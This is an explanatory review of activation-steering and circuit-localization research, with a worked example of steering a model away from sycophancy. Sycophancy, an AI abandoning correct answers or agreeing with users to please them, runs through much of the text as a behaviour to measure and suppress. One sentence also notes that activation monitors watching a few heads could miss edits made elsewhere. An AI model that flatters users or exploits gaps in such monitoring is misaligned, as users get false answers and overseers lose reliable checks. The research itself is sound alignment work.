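Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, use the same directions to find a circuit and to steer it. They propose that an answer token, processed on its own, activates the components that would produce it as an answer. For a question about the capital of France, they run the model on "Paris" alone and on "Rome" alone, and subtract the final-layer activations to get a direction $\Delta r$. They then run two prompts, one asking about France and one about Italy, and record the difference $\Delta o_c$ in each component's output. With $W_c$ the component's output matrix, its score is

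$$S_c = \Delta o_c \cdot \frac{W_c^\top \Delta r}{\lVert \Delta r \rVert}$$

This measures how far the component moves the residual stream toward "Paris" and away from "Rome". It is close to direct logit attribution, but uses the difference between two answer activations instead of an unembedding direction.

The method scores connections by estimating how much of the relevant signal in a head's queries, keys and values came from each earlier component. It weights these three channels by testing the head with all eight combinations of normal and corrupted inputs. It then passes importance backward from the last layer, so a component's importance includes what it contributes through later components.

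None of this requires gradients, and the resulting circuits come close to those found using gradients. One benchmark measures the average gap between a circuit's performance and the full model's over a range of circuit sizes. On IOI, the gap was 0.01 to 0.06 across four models, compared with 0.00 to 0.03 for the best gradient method. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.2 1B, the gap was 0.13, compared with 0.05.

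To steer, the researchers move the activations of selected heads away from the current answer's direction and toward another's. They compared this with activation patching on 100 IOI prompts, trying to make the model give the wrong name. At full strength, the probability of the correct name fell to 0.014 with steering and to 0.0 with patching. The difference is larger in the logits, the scores before the softmax. Steering left the wrong name ahead by 4.07 logits and patching by 7.34, which correspond to odds of about 59 to 1 and 1,500 to 1. This shows that the directions can control the answer. The comparison doesn't include random heads, so it gives little evidence about whether the circuit is a good guide to which heads to steer.

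Saurez and colleagues also steered emotions in Llama 3.2 1B using directions from prompts such as "Answer with joy". The table gives the percentage of responses that a classifier assigned to the intended emotion and the percentage of factual questions that the steered model answered correctly.

| Emotion | Instruction in the prompt | Steering | Factual accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 49.0 | 87.8 | 100 |
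| Sadness | 53.1 | 89.8 | 81 |
| Surprise | 32.7 | 79.6 | 93 |
| Disgust | 75.5 | 67.3 | 78 |
| Anger | 55.1 | 24.5 | 96 |

Steering averaged 69.8% and prompting 53.1%, but for anger, steering did less than half as well as prompting. With negative emotions, the steered model sometimes garbled names, writing "Albert Sissoar" for Albert Einstein. The researchers ranked the heads only by their direct scores and chose how many to steer, 25, based on performance. The emotion results therefore support the choice of directions, but they don't test whether knowing the connections helps.

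### Changing a state or biasing an answer

A circuit passes intermediate results from one component to another, so an edit could in principle replace one of these results and leave later components to use the new value. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 5 and the next step is to add 2. If an edit changes the stored total to 3, the model should answer 5. If the next step is to add 4 instead, the same edit should make the model answer 7. An edit that only makes the answer "5" more likely would produce 5 in both cases.

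In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a position through a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the activation at that bit's token, within a 16-dimensional subspace at layer 12, but left the written token unchanged. They then checked whether the model applied the next move to the original state or the edited one.

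The task had two versions, based on the mathematical groups Q8 and D8, with different rules for updating the hidden bit. The model continued from the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's output generally changed to match. This is strong evidence that the edit changed a state the model uses in its computation.

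The route from the edited state to the next one differed between the versions. In Q8, blocking a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. In D8, blocking any one component removed at most 24%, and a route of four connections accounted for 68.7%. In both versions, one or two dimensions were enough to hold the edited value. A practitioner can therefore edit a value in very few dimensions even when the computation that uses it is spread across several connections.

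Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, which are built from a small set of attention heads. In a prompt with translation examples such as "dog → perro", these heads bring information about the task to the final token. Researchers find the heads by activation patching, using a prompt with shuffled answers, as in the antonym example. They sum the heads' average outputs to get the function vector, then add it at the final token. A vector built from a handful of heads can be enough to make a model translate, but that doesn't show that it recreates the state the model normally uses.

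In the Q8 task, a function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the direct edit's rate. Only 6% to 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace that held the state, compared with the 0.4% expected for a random vector. The two edits therefore overlap, but only in a small part of the function vector.

They also tested ordinary word tasks, converting words to the past tense in a Qwen model and translating words into Spanish in a Llama model. The table shows how far each edit moved the model toward the right answer on a shuffled prompt. A score of 1 means the edit moved the model as far as replacing the final token's activation at the chosen layer and every later one with its value from the correct prompt.

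| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Random direction or other vectors of the same length | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

The "natural change" is the distance between the activations on the shuffled and correct prompts. At their usual strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as this change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and scaling them down removed nearly all their effect. Substituting the activation from the correct prompt had almost no effect at the chosen layer. In these two cases, steering worked without recreating the model's normal activation. In Qwen, several other vectors of the same length worked better than the intended one, so much of the effect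 was not specific to the task.

The ratios may be large partly because the researchers intervened at early layers (7 and 8). They chose these layers because steering worked well there, but attention may not yet have moved much task information to the final token, which would make both the natural change and the effect of copying it small. The researchers also tested only one task and layer per model and left open whether the task state lies at other positions, so the ratios may not be typical of steering vectors.

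The distinction matters most when the model has to keep reasoning after the edit. An edit can change the tone by making certain words more likely, but an edit that corrects a quantity or fact has to affect later steps correctly. Researchers can test this by keeping the edit fixed, changing the next question, and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

### When different inputs give different circuits

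Steering a fixed target relies on the same circuit handling every input. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fell into distinct groups. In GPT-2 Small, the groups depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia 160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. The same heads received different signals in different groups. When given the task in other languages, the model reused many components, but the signals between them were often specific to the language. A set of heads may therefore remain a good target when the prompt format changes, even if the vector for those heads needs rebuilding.

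Circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits from each set of inputs, using new examples each time. In their 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three. Yet a circuit from one sample did about as well on data from another, with accuracy ratios of 0.990 to 1.017 across the five models. They also compared circuits for rare and common words. In all but the smallest model, connections shared by at least three of the five input conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' performance. They recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

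In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits for the same task by penalizing overlap. They found two IOI circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each scored 100% with every other connection set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either one. They also found a circuit with just three connections, and they could still find other good circuits after excluding any one of the three.

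They interpret this as evidence that a model normally has many distinct, partly redundant mechanisms for the same task, with few connections in common. But removing the smaller circuit leaves more than 90% of the larger one in place, and the remaining model chooses the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as guessing. So the larger circuit can do the task alone, but it does not take over when the smaller one is missing. A search over some 32,500 connections may find combinations that work in isolation but play a lesser role in the intact model. A circuit that passes a sufficiency test is therefore only a candidate target for steering.

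CircuitSteer is less sensitive to unstable connections because it averages many features into one vector per layer. When Saadatinia and colleagues redrew both sets of prompts on Gemma, the old and new sets of links had an overlap of 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.77 for toxicity, where 1 means identical. The vectors still had cosine similarities of 0.90 or more. The choice of contrast prompts mattered more, at least for sycophancy. With an independent draw of contrast prompts from the same source, steering reduced sycophancy by 0.014 instead of 0.070. With Wikipedia articles or web pages as the contrast, steering had no effect on sycophancy, probably because the specificity score could no longer separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format.

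## Whether locating a behavior shows where to steer it

Most of the selection procedures so far are based on the assumption that the best place to change a behavior is where researchers find it. Many researchers also assume the reverse, that a successful edit is evidence that the behavior is located where they edited. Experiments now provide evidence against both assumptions.

### Facts found in one layer and changed in another

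*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. The edits changed the model's weights, which steering leaves alone, but choosing where to steer by locating a behavior relies on the same assumption.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original MLP outputs at one token in a few neighboring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

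$$T = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring some layers brought "Seattle" back to 0.462, for example, $T$ would be 0.5. Layers with a high $T$ carry the fact.

Next they tested the assumption with ROME, a method that writes a new fact into the weights of one MLP layer. They edited 652 facts that GPT-J knew and checked whether ROME worked best on each fact at the layers where tracing had found it. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

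ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so that test had little variation for tracing to explain. The wider comparison, across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, is more convincing. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most for an artificial edit that used the same noised input as tracing.

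Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

Locating a behavior does sometimes show where to steer it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with edit success over windows of layers instead of fact by fact. The rank correlation was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream, where edits worked over a much broader range of layers than tracing identified. Findings on removing knowledge from a model's weights are also mixed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, reject the idea that confining an update to located parameters inherently indicates effective removal. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found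 that results differed starkly with the method used to locate the components.

### Optimized edits at random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined the question for steering. They repeated the setup of Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) on Alpaca-7B, using probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and adding the usual difference-in-means vectors to make answers more truthful. For comparison, they drew 16 random heads, built their vectors the same way, and repeated the draw 16 times. They tested every set over a range of steering strengths.

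Steering the selected heads scored clearly higher than steering the random sets on the usual metric, the product of truthfulness and informativeness ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Most researchers would have stopped there and concluded that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch suspected the vectors. The probe and the steering vector both come from the same activations, so a head where the probe does badly may also get a noisy vector. The comparison then confuses a poor location with a poor edit. To separate them, they looked for the best edit available at each location by training it. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads in one layer, the trained edit is

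$$h' = h + (a \cdot z)\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} W^i b^i$$

where $h$ is the residual stream after the attention block and $z$ stacks the outputs of all the layer's heads. The vector $b^i$ is the direction added at head $i$, and $a$ makes the strength depend on the current input. Training raised the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, up to a set limit.

Training these edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as applying the same training to the attention output matrices of every layer, which the paper uses as a stand-in for fine-tuning the whole model. But training them at the random heads often worked just as well, even though these same heads had failed with standard vectors.

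Because a trained edit to 16 heads might have enough freedom to succeed whichever heads were chosen, the researchers also sampled 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five of the edits matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 210 of the model's heads would work equally well, though with only 24 sampled, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 430.

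This shows that a successful edit doesn't establish where a behavior is located. If hundreds of heads can each make the model truthful, then making it truthful by editing one head doesn't show that truthfulness is located there. This also makes monitoring less reliable, because someone watching a few "truthfulness heads" could miss a change made through any of the others.

The choice of head still mattered, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short of full fine-tuning, but probe accuracy didn't identify the good ones. The formula restricts where the edit writes, but $a$ takes in the outputs of all the heads in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore set its strength using information from a more informative head in the same layer.

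The first experiment's result still holds for simple vectors, since selecting heads helped a great deal when the edit was a difference-in-means vector. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Causal selection was better in 94% of comparisons for added vectors but 44% for trained edits. Training needs access to gradients and labeled pairs (Wang and Veitch used 6,560), so many practitioners will stay with simple vectors and still have reason to select their targets. The probe-selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores after optimization, which may mean that they influence how the model ranks given answers more than what it writes.

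A better direction can improve steering at the same location. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) identified the directions at each layer that most affect later computation and restricted linear probes to them. Median accuracy for detecting a concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially, especially in early and middle layers. Ordinary probes evidently relied partly on directions that predict a concept but have little effect on the output.

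### The same location with very different control

In the truthfulness experiments, many locations gave the same control. But in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) found that similar locations gave very different control. They studied sign errors in mathematics, where a model writes a minus instead of a plus, or vice versa, but does everything else correctly. When calculating one determinant, Qwen 2.5 72B got every product right but wrote one wrong sign and answered 323 instead of 83.

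The study covered five models and two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. The researchers replayed each model's own solution up to the token before the sign. They then applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after every layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which sign was ahead and by how many logits. They treated the layer with the largest lead as the location of the decision. For 70% to 100% of clear errors, depending on the model and task, that layer was in the last quarter of the network.

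They steered each model by subtracting, at two late layers, a direction that separates minus from plus. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the criteria for success, recorded their predictions, and then tested them on 2,253 new cases. The table shows results for the strongest standard dose. The flip rates are for new cases where the model had written a minus.

| Model | Errors located late, determinants | Flipped in wrong solutions, determinants | Flipped in wrong solutions, integration | Flipped in correct solutions, determinants |
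|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 41% | 54% | 75% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% | 70% | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 24% | 40% | 40% |

Phi-4 had the most consistently late decisions and hardly responded to steering. Llama responded the most, at 93%, but that is 13 of only 14 cases. Even so, the gap between Phi-4 and the other models is far too large to be chance.

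The edit removes minus signs whether they are right or wrong, as the last column shows. In Llama, it reversed 74 of 76 correct ones. The flip rates therefore measure how easily an edit can change a decision, and a practitioner could not use this direction to correct mistakes.

Two controls support the choice of direction and layers. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 cases, and edits at middle layers had almost no effect. Locating the decision therefore helped to rule out some layers, although a direction taken from the unembedding matrix would probably suit late layers whatever the task. It could not show which model would respond to steering, because the decision occurred late in all five. In four of them, it also occurred late on simple subtraction problems that they nearly always got right, so a late location may just be typical of how models write a sign.

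The results met 23 of the 29 recorded predictions, including the prediction that Phi-4 would barely respond. The Phi-4 prediction was based on the first 1,000 cases, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the result from the location alone.

### Why Phi-4 resisted

Phi-4 favored the wrong sign by unusually large margins. On determinant errors, the wrong sign's median lead over the other sign was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 54 million to one. Median leads were between 0.5 and 3 logits in Mistral and mostly between 5.5 and 7.5 in the other three models. On integration, most of Phi-4's leads were between 28 and 32 logits.

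The edit reduced these leads roughly in proportion to their size. After the strongest standard dose, a determinant error kept about 58% of its lead, so one that started at 17.8 logits would end near 10. In the first batch, only the two cases with the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75, flipped.

By direct logit attribution, 15 MLP layers between layers 24 and 39 pushed toward the wrong sign on determinants. The two layers the researchers steered supplied only 19% of that push. Replacing the outputs of all 15 with their averages reduced the wrong sign's lead by just 1.34 logits and flipped the sign in four cases.

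Removing all 15 reduced the lead much less than expected from the loss of their direct contributions. Attention supplied some of the lead, but other components may also have compensated for the removal.

Much stronger edits could overturn some of Phi-4's decisions. At four times the strongest standard dose, steering layer 37 flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and steering layer 39 flipped 29 of 40 integration errors. Setting the dose separately for each case, based on that case's measured response to weaker edits, flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors. So the direction does influence the sign in Phi-4, but nobody could have predicted the necessary strength from the location.

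Agarwal and colleagues propose a further explanation that fits their results less well. They distinguish layers that always push toward minus ("stamps") from layers that strengthen whichever sign is already ahead ("amplifiers"), and they argue that amplifiers resist subtraction and stamps do not. But Llama, which they call a pure amplifier, flipped more often on both tasks than Qwen, their clearest example of a stamp. The size of the lead seems to predict flips better, although Qwen flipped 40% of the time on integration despite a median lead of 17.3 logits in a batch of ten.

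### Redundancy and self-repair

When researchers remove one component, others can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer during factual recall increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this to single attention heads and to text like the models' training data. It found this compensation, called self-repair, in many later layers of several models, but the repair was incomplete and varied from case to case.

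*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a simpler explanation of apparent repair. It proposes that some later components already oppose an earlier one in the intact model, so removing the earlier component also removes the opposition. Suppose a head adds 5 to a token's score and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 2. Deleting the head lowers the score by only 3. A researcher who expected a drop of 5 would conclude that something had made up the difference, but the neuron had only stopped subtracting 2.

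On this account, the same opposition would weaken steering. If the neuron's response is proportional, doubling the head's output adds another 5 directly but only 3 overall. Direct logit attribution would overestimate the edit's effect because it counts only the 5. Phi-4's integration errors may be an extreme case, since disabling its late layers increased the wrong sign's lead. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this may have released opposing signals.

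When several components write the same signal, removing any one of them has little effect, but a strong addition at any one may still work. That would help explain why so many single heads could control truthfulness, and why Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found knockouts no better than chance for choosing heads to steer. When other components strongly counteract a component, it can look important by its direct contribution and still be a weak target. Testing the planned edit itself can reveal both problems.

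### When better edits don't help either

Optimizing the edits made randomly chosen heads work for steering truthfulness, but this doesn't happen for every behavior. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, the synthetic reasoning task mentioned earlier. The model must combine six numbers to reach a target, backtracking from dead ends. By the end of a solution, a probe could distinguish correct from incorrect attempts with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

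Steering did almost nothing useful. In the main comparison of attention heads, difference-in-means vectors at best corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong. Vectors trained directly to raise the probability of correct final answers corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Steering all 22 available heads with probe directions corrected 3 and spoiled 7.

No edit worked, so selected heads had no consistent advantage over random ones. The failure of even the trained vectors is more informative. The right next step in this game depends on the numbers left, so there may be no single vector that makes the model choose well. Truthfulness on misconception questions may be easier to steer because a general shift, such as toward caution, can improve many answers at once.

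*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a similar gap in medical question answering. A probe's confidence on a question was almost uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that question (correlation −0.002). About 88% of the difference between the contrasted examples overlapped with signals the model needed for the task, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

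### Forecasting control from a small trial

If location is a weak guide to where to steer, a quick test of the edit itself may be a better one. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of a weak edit predict those of a stronger one. They built 3,000 test items from nine question-answering and reasoning datasets. Each item had questions about a target fact, questions about related facts, and questions testing general ability. For every question, they measured how strongly Qwen3-1.7B favored the right answer over a wrong one.

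They counted an edit as moving the target only if its effect was larger than those of 95% of edits along random directions, and they set two damage thresholds in the same way. A "clean" edit moved the target without crossing either damage threshold. The best kind of learned direction had a clean effect at some strength in 12.3% of cases, only modestly more than the 8.9% for random directions.

The researchers then tried to predict the effects of edits at strengths 0.25 and 0.5 with two predictors. The first used the model's initial preferences, a description of the item and method, and static localization measures, such as how well the activations separated right from wrong statements. The second used all of this plus the measured effects of a trial edit at strength 0.1. The table gives their scores on 500 items, where a score of 0.5 again means chance.

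| Outcome to predict | Static signals only | With the small trial |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the target | 0.678 | 0.798 |
| Damages related facts | 0.568 | 0.840 |
| Damages general ability | 0.535 | 0.822 |
| Clean effect at some strength | 0.670 | 0.783 |

The static signals barely predicted damage, while a trial with a weak version of the edit predicted it well. The same pattern held in two other small models. It isn't surprising that a weak edit predicts the effects of a stronger one, but the trial takes little enough compute to be practical.

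In a test on 100 items, a program used these forecasts to choose a strength or to make no edit. It needed about 2.6 trials per case, compared with 26 for a full scan. When suppressing an answer, it reduced damage to related facts from 6.0% with a fixed strength to 1.8%. It made no edit in 45% of cases. Skipping that many cases at random would have reduced the damage to about 3.3%, and the rest of the reduction came from the program's choices of strength and of which cases to skip.

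Steering had a small benefit over not steering for suppression, but its benefit for strengthening an answer was not statistically clear. These results measured which of two given answers the models preferred. When the models wrote freely, steering didn't reliably correct wrong answers.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) had more success with a static measure. Across 24 families of concepts, steering was stronger when the concept's direction aligned with the model's output vocabulary. The two findings are compatible because this measure estimates what an edit would write, while many of Jing and colleagues' static signals measure how well activations separate two kinds of statement. Predicting which concepts are steerable may also be easier than predicting an edit's effect on one fact.

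### Side effects and several goals

Localization may reduce side effects even where it doesn't increase the largest achievable change. Wang and Veitch's result doesn't rule this out, because their main score covers truthfulness and informativeness. An optimized edit at a random head could match one at a selected head on that score and still disturb unrelated abilities more.

Researchers have tested this reply, with mixed results. Izawa and colleagues found that editing three persona heads kept text more coherent than editing the whole residual stream. In music and audio generation, *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) compared edits that preserved the original recording equally well. Steering only the layers found by activation patching produced more of the intended change than steering every layer. Steering all the other layers often produced no intended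 change. The size of the benefit depended on the steering method.

Both studies compare a small target with a much larger one, so some of the advantage could come from editing less. Steering a random target of the same size controls for that. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) used this control on models that answer questions about images, steering 1 to 12 heads, depending on the model, to improve answers about directions such as left and right. Steering random heads didn't reproduce the gains, but steering the selected heads did more harm to answers on general image questions.

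This is weaker evidence against the reply than it might seem, because an edit that has little effect will also do little harm. A fair test would raise the strength at the random heads until they produced the same benefit, if they can, and then compare the harm. It would also need several random sets of heads, since the random heads in this study gave very inconsistent results. As the researchers suggest, lowering the strength at the selected heads might also reduce their side effects.

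Before running any tests, *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) set a standard for permanent weight edits that included side effects. It compared updating only the located layers with updating all layers in five model families, using the same training data. To count as worthwhile, the local update had to use at most a third as many trainable parameters and either correct the agent's failures at least as well or do less damage. The results varied by model.

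Another reply is that location may matter more when a model must meet several goals at once. A head in Alpaca-7B can write to the residual stream in at most 128 independent directions, so several edits at the same head could interfere even if each works alone. The evidence is indirect. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) combined pairs of edits for output language, conciseness and jailbreaking in four models. Combinations could succeed when each edit was made at its own best layer, which was earlier for language and nearer the middle for conciseness and jailbreaking.

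The researchers identified those layers by how well steering worked there, so the result is better evidence for testing each goal separately than for locating each goal first. The vectors were also nearly perpendicular, which the researchers suggest may explain the lack of interference. A direct test would apply two or more optimized edits together, using either selected or random heads, and check whether the random heads still performed as well as the selected ones.

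## A worked selection, with costs and signs of failure

This example uses an invented model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads (1,024 in total). The model abandons correct answers when users object, and its developer has 50 contrast pairs for steering it away from this. In each pair, the model has answered a question correctly, and the user replies "I doubt that answer" in one version and "I trust that answer" in the other. The model's scores below are illustrative, but the compute requirements follow from the number of heads and prompts, and the results credited to named studies are real.

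### Setting the measures

Sycophancy covers several behaviors, so the developer has to pick one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In Qwen3-30B, the sycophantic agreement direction had 13 times as much effect as the genuine agreement direction on how soon the model gave in to a user. A score that combines praise with sycophantic agreement could therefore hide a failure on either.

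*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows why measuring whether a model caves in to users takes two rates: how often it drops a correct answer when the user objects without evidence, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to resist pressure on fact-checking questions, its rate of dropped correct answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its rate of justified corrections also fell, by 49 to 54 points. Activation steering produced the same kind of tradeoff.

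A third measure is agreement with true statements. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama 3 8B at one layer and tested both sides of each topic. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had endorsed two opposite opinions, but also by 14% on established facts, such as that the Earth is round. Testing only false claims would have missed the drop on facts, because the model already rejected false claims. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a similar edit made a model begin its reply about 2 + 2 = 4 with "No" before stating that the equation is a fact.

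The judge should score what the answer claims and ignore its tone. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the steered model apologizes, tells the user they are "absolutely correct to question me", and then repeats its correct answer. A search for apologies would count that as a failure. The same judge can also rate coherence, as in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which uses one prompt for both scores.

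The developer uses the 50 pairs to build vectors and rank heads, sets aside 100 validation prompts for each of the three measures, and leaves another 300 per measure, from different sources, unused until the end. The unsteered model writes all the first answers, so that every method is tested on the same answers and objections. The developer also sets minimums in advance: the steered model must still correct at least 55% of wrong answers when given evidence, affirm at least 92% of true statements, and score at least 85 out of 100 for coherence.

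### Trying a prompt and a single layer first

Genadi and colleagues compared a system prompt with head steering on two small models. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that each model dropped after the user objected.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random directions added to heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
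| Probe directions added to selected heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

The prompt had no effect on Gemma but produced about half the improvement on Llama. Random directions produced a third of it, so part of Llama's gain may come from disturbing the heads in any way. The Gemma result is also fragile. If the test set had 164 questions, which would fit the percentages, steering reduced the dropped answers only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90.

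Open-source tools make a one-layer vector easy to test. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM toolkit that includes one-layer vectors, ITI's probes and PASTA, and can sweep settings and plot the tradeoffs. The toolkit doesn't yet search for the best settings automatically, and it runs on a library much slower than engines built for speed. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built *EasySteer* on one of those engines, vLLM, and report that it runs 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as existing steering frameworks. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) describes a toolkit that also helps create contrast pairs.

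Steering can change an answer without improving it. In the IBM toolkit's sycophancy example, Llama 2 7B agrees before steering with a user who claims to be a renowned researcher. After steering at layer 15, it replies that it is only an AI assistant without personal opinions. Miehling and colleagues call this more balanced, but a developer who wants the model to defend correct answers should count it as an evasion.

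A ready-made vector is also worth a quick test. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that persona vectors not designed to target sycophancy rival vectors that were. The paper used a separate tuning set to choose steering strengths, because some of its strongest edits to a Qwen model degraded the output.

Here are the illustrative validation results for our invented model.

| Method | Correct answers dropped (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | True statements affirmed (%) | Coherence |
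|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 60 | 97 | 92 |
| System prompt | 38 | 59 | 96 | 92 |
| One layer, strongest setting | 24 | 41 | 79 | 86 |
| One layer, strongest setting within the limits | 40 | 56 | 93 | 91 |

The third row has the best sycophancy score but is unusable. Within the limits, the vector does slightly worse than the prompt, so the attention heads have to beat the prompt's 38%.

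### What each ranking costs

The developer can rank the heads in several ways, with very different costs.

| Ranking method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 50 pairs × 2 examples | 100 passes, plus 1,024 small classifiers |
| Attribution patching | 50 pairs × 3 passes | 150 passes |
| Activation patching | 1,024 heads × 50 pairs × 2 answers | 102,400 scored passes |
| Steering each head on the 50 prompts | 1,024 heads × 50 prompts | 51,200 generated answers |
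| PASTA's profiling | 1,024 heads × 1,000 examples × 4 tasks | 4,096,000 generations |

Scored passes and generated answers take different amounts of time, because a pass processes a finished text once, while an answer takes one step for every new token. If a pass takes 0.05 seconds and an answer takes 4 seconds, attribution patching takes about 8 seconds and activation patching 85 minutes. Steering each head on the 50 prompts takes 57 hours, and generating four million answers takes 190 days. Processing prompts in batches would shorten all of these times. Running the two saved answers of each pair separately would raise the total for attribution patching to about 250 passes, which is still negligible.

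Probing takes about as little compute, but 100 examples are too few to rank 1,024 heads reliably. With 20 examples held out for testing, a head that carries no information has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, so about 21 useless heads would reach 75% accuracy by luck. Many others might score 100% just by detecting the word "doubt" or "trust".

Our developer chooses attribution patching. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran their patching experiments with NNsight, an open-source library for reading and changing a model's activations. Their sycophancy steering transferred poorly, possibly because they used a single haiku template. The developer therefore rewords some of the pairs before ranking, using phrases such as "That seems wrong" and "That seems right".

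### Comparing a broad edit with a narrow one

A fair comparison needs a common measure of size. Suppose a broad edit adds a vector $s_i$ at each layer with strength $\alpha$, and a narrow edit adds a vector $t_j$ at each selected head with strength $\beta$. We measure the head vectors after the output matrix, so that both kinds are in the residual stream. The total lengths added are $\alpha\sum_i \lVert s_i\rVert$ and $\beta\sum_j \lVert t_j\rVert$. Setting them equal gives

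$$\beta = \alpha\,\frac{\sum_i \lVert s_i\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert t_j\rVert}$$

Tallini and colleagues use this rule to match LocUS to an edit at every layer. In our model, the lengths of the 32 layer vectors sum to 32 and the lengths of 40 head vectors sum to 2, so an every-layer edit at strength 1 matches a head edit at strength 16.

At strength 1, a difference-in-means edit moves each edited head's output about as far as changing "doubt" to "trust" would. At strength 16, the narrow edit moves each output 16 times that far, probably to values that later layers never received in training.

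The push can also be concentrated in a few layers. The average head vector has length 0.05, or 0.8 after scaling. If ten of the heads are in one layer and their vectors point the same way, that layer adds a vector of length 8 to the stream, compared with 1 for the broad edit. Even if the ten vectors are perpendicular to each other, their sum has length $0.8\sqrt{10} \approx 2.5$.

Multipliers used in practice can be even larger. To reduce sycophancy in Mistral-7B, Tallini and colleagues steered 42 heads at a strength of 54 with full vectors and 105 with vectors confined to word-related directions. The second is higher mainly because confining a vector shortens it. They describe the matching as heuristic, since adding up lengths ignores direction and how edits at successive layers build on each other. The matched strength is therefore a reference point for a sweep, and the best setting may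 be well below it.

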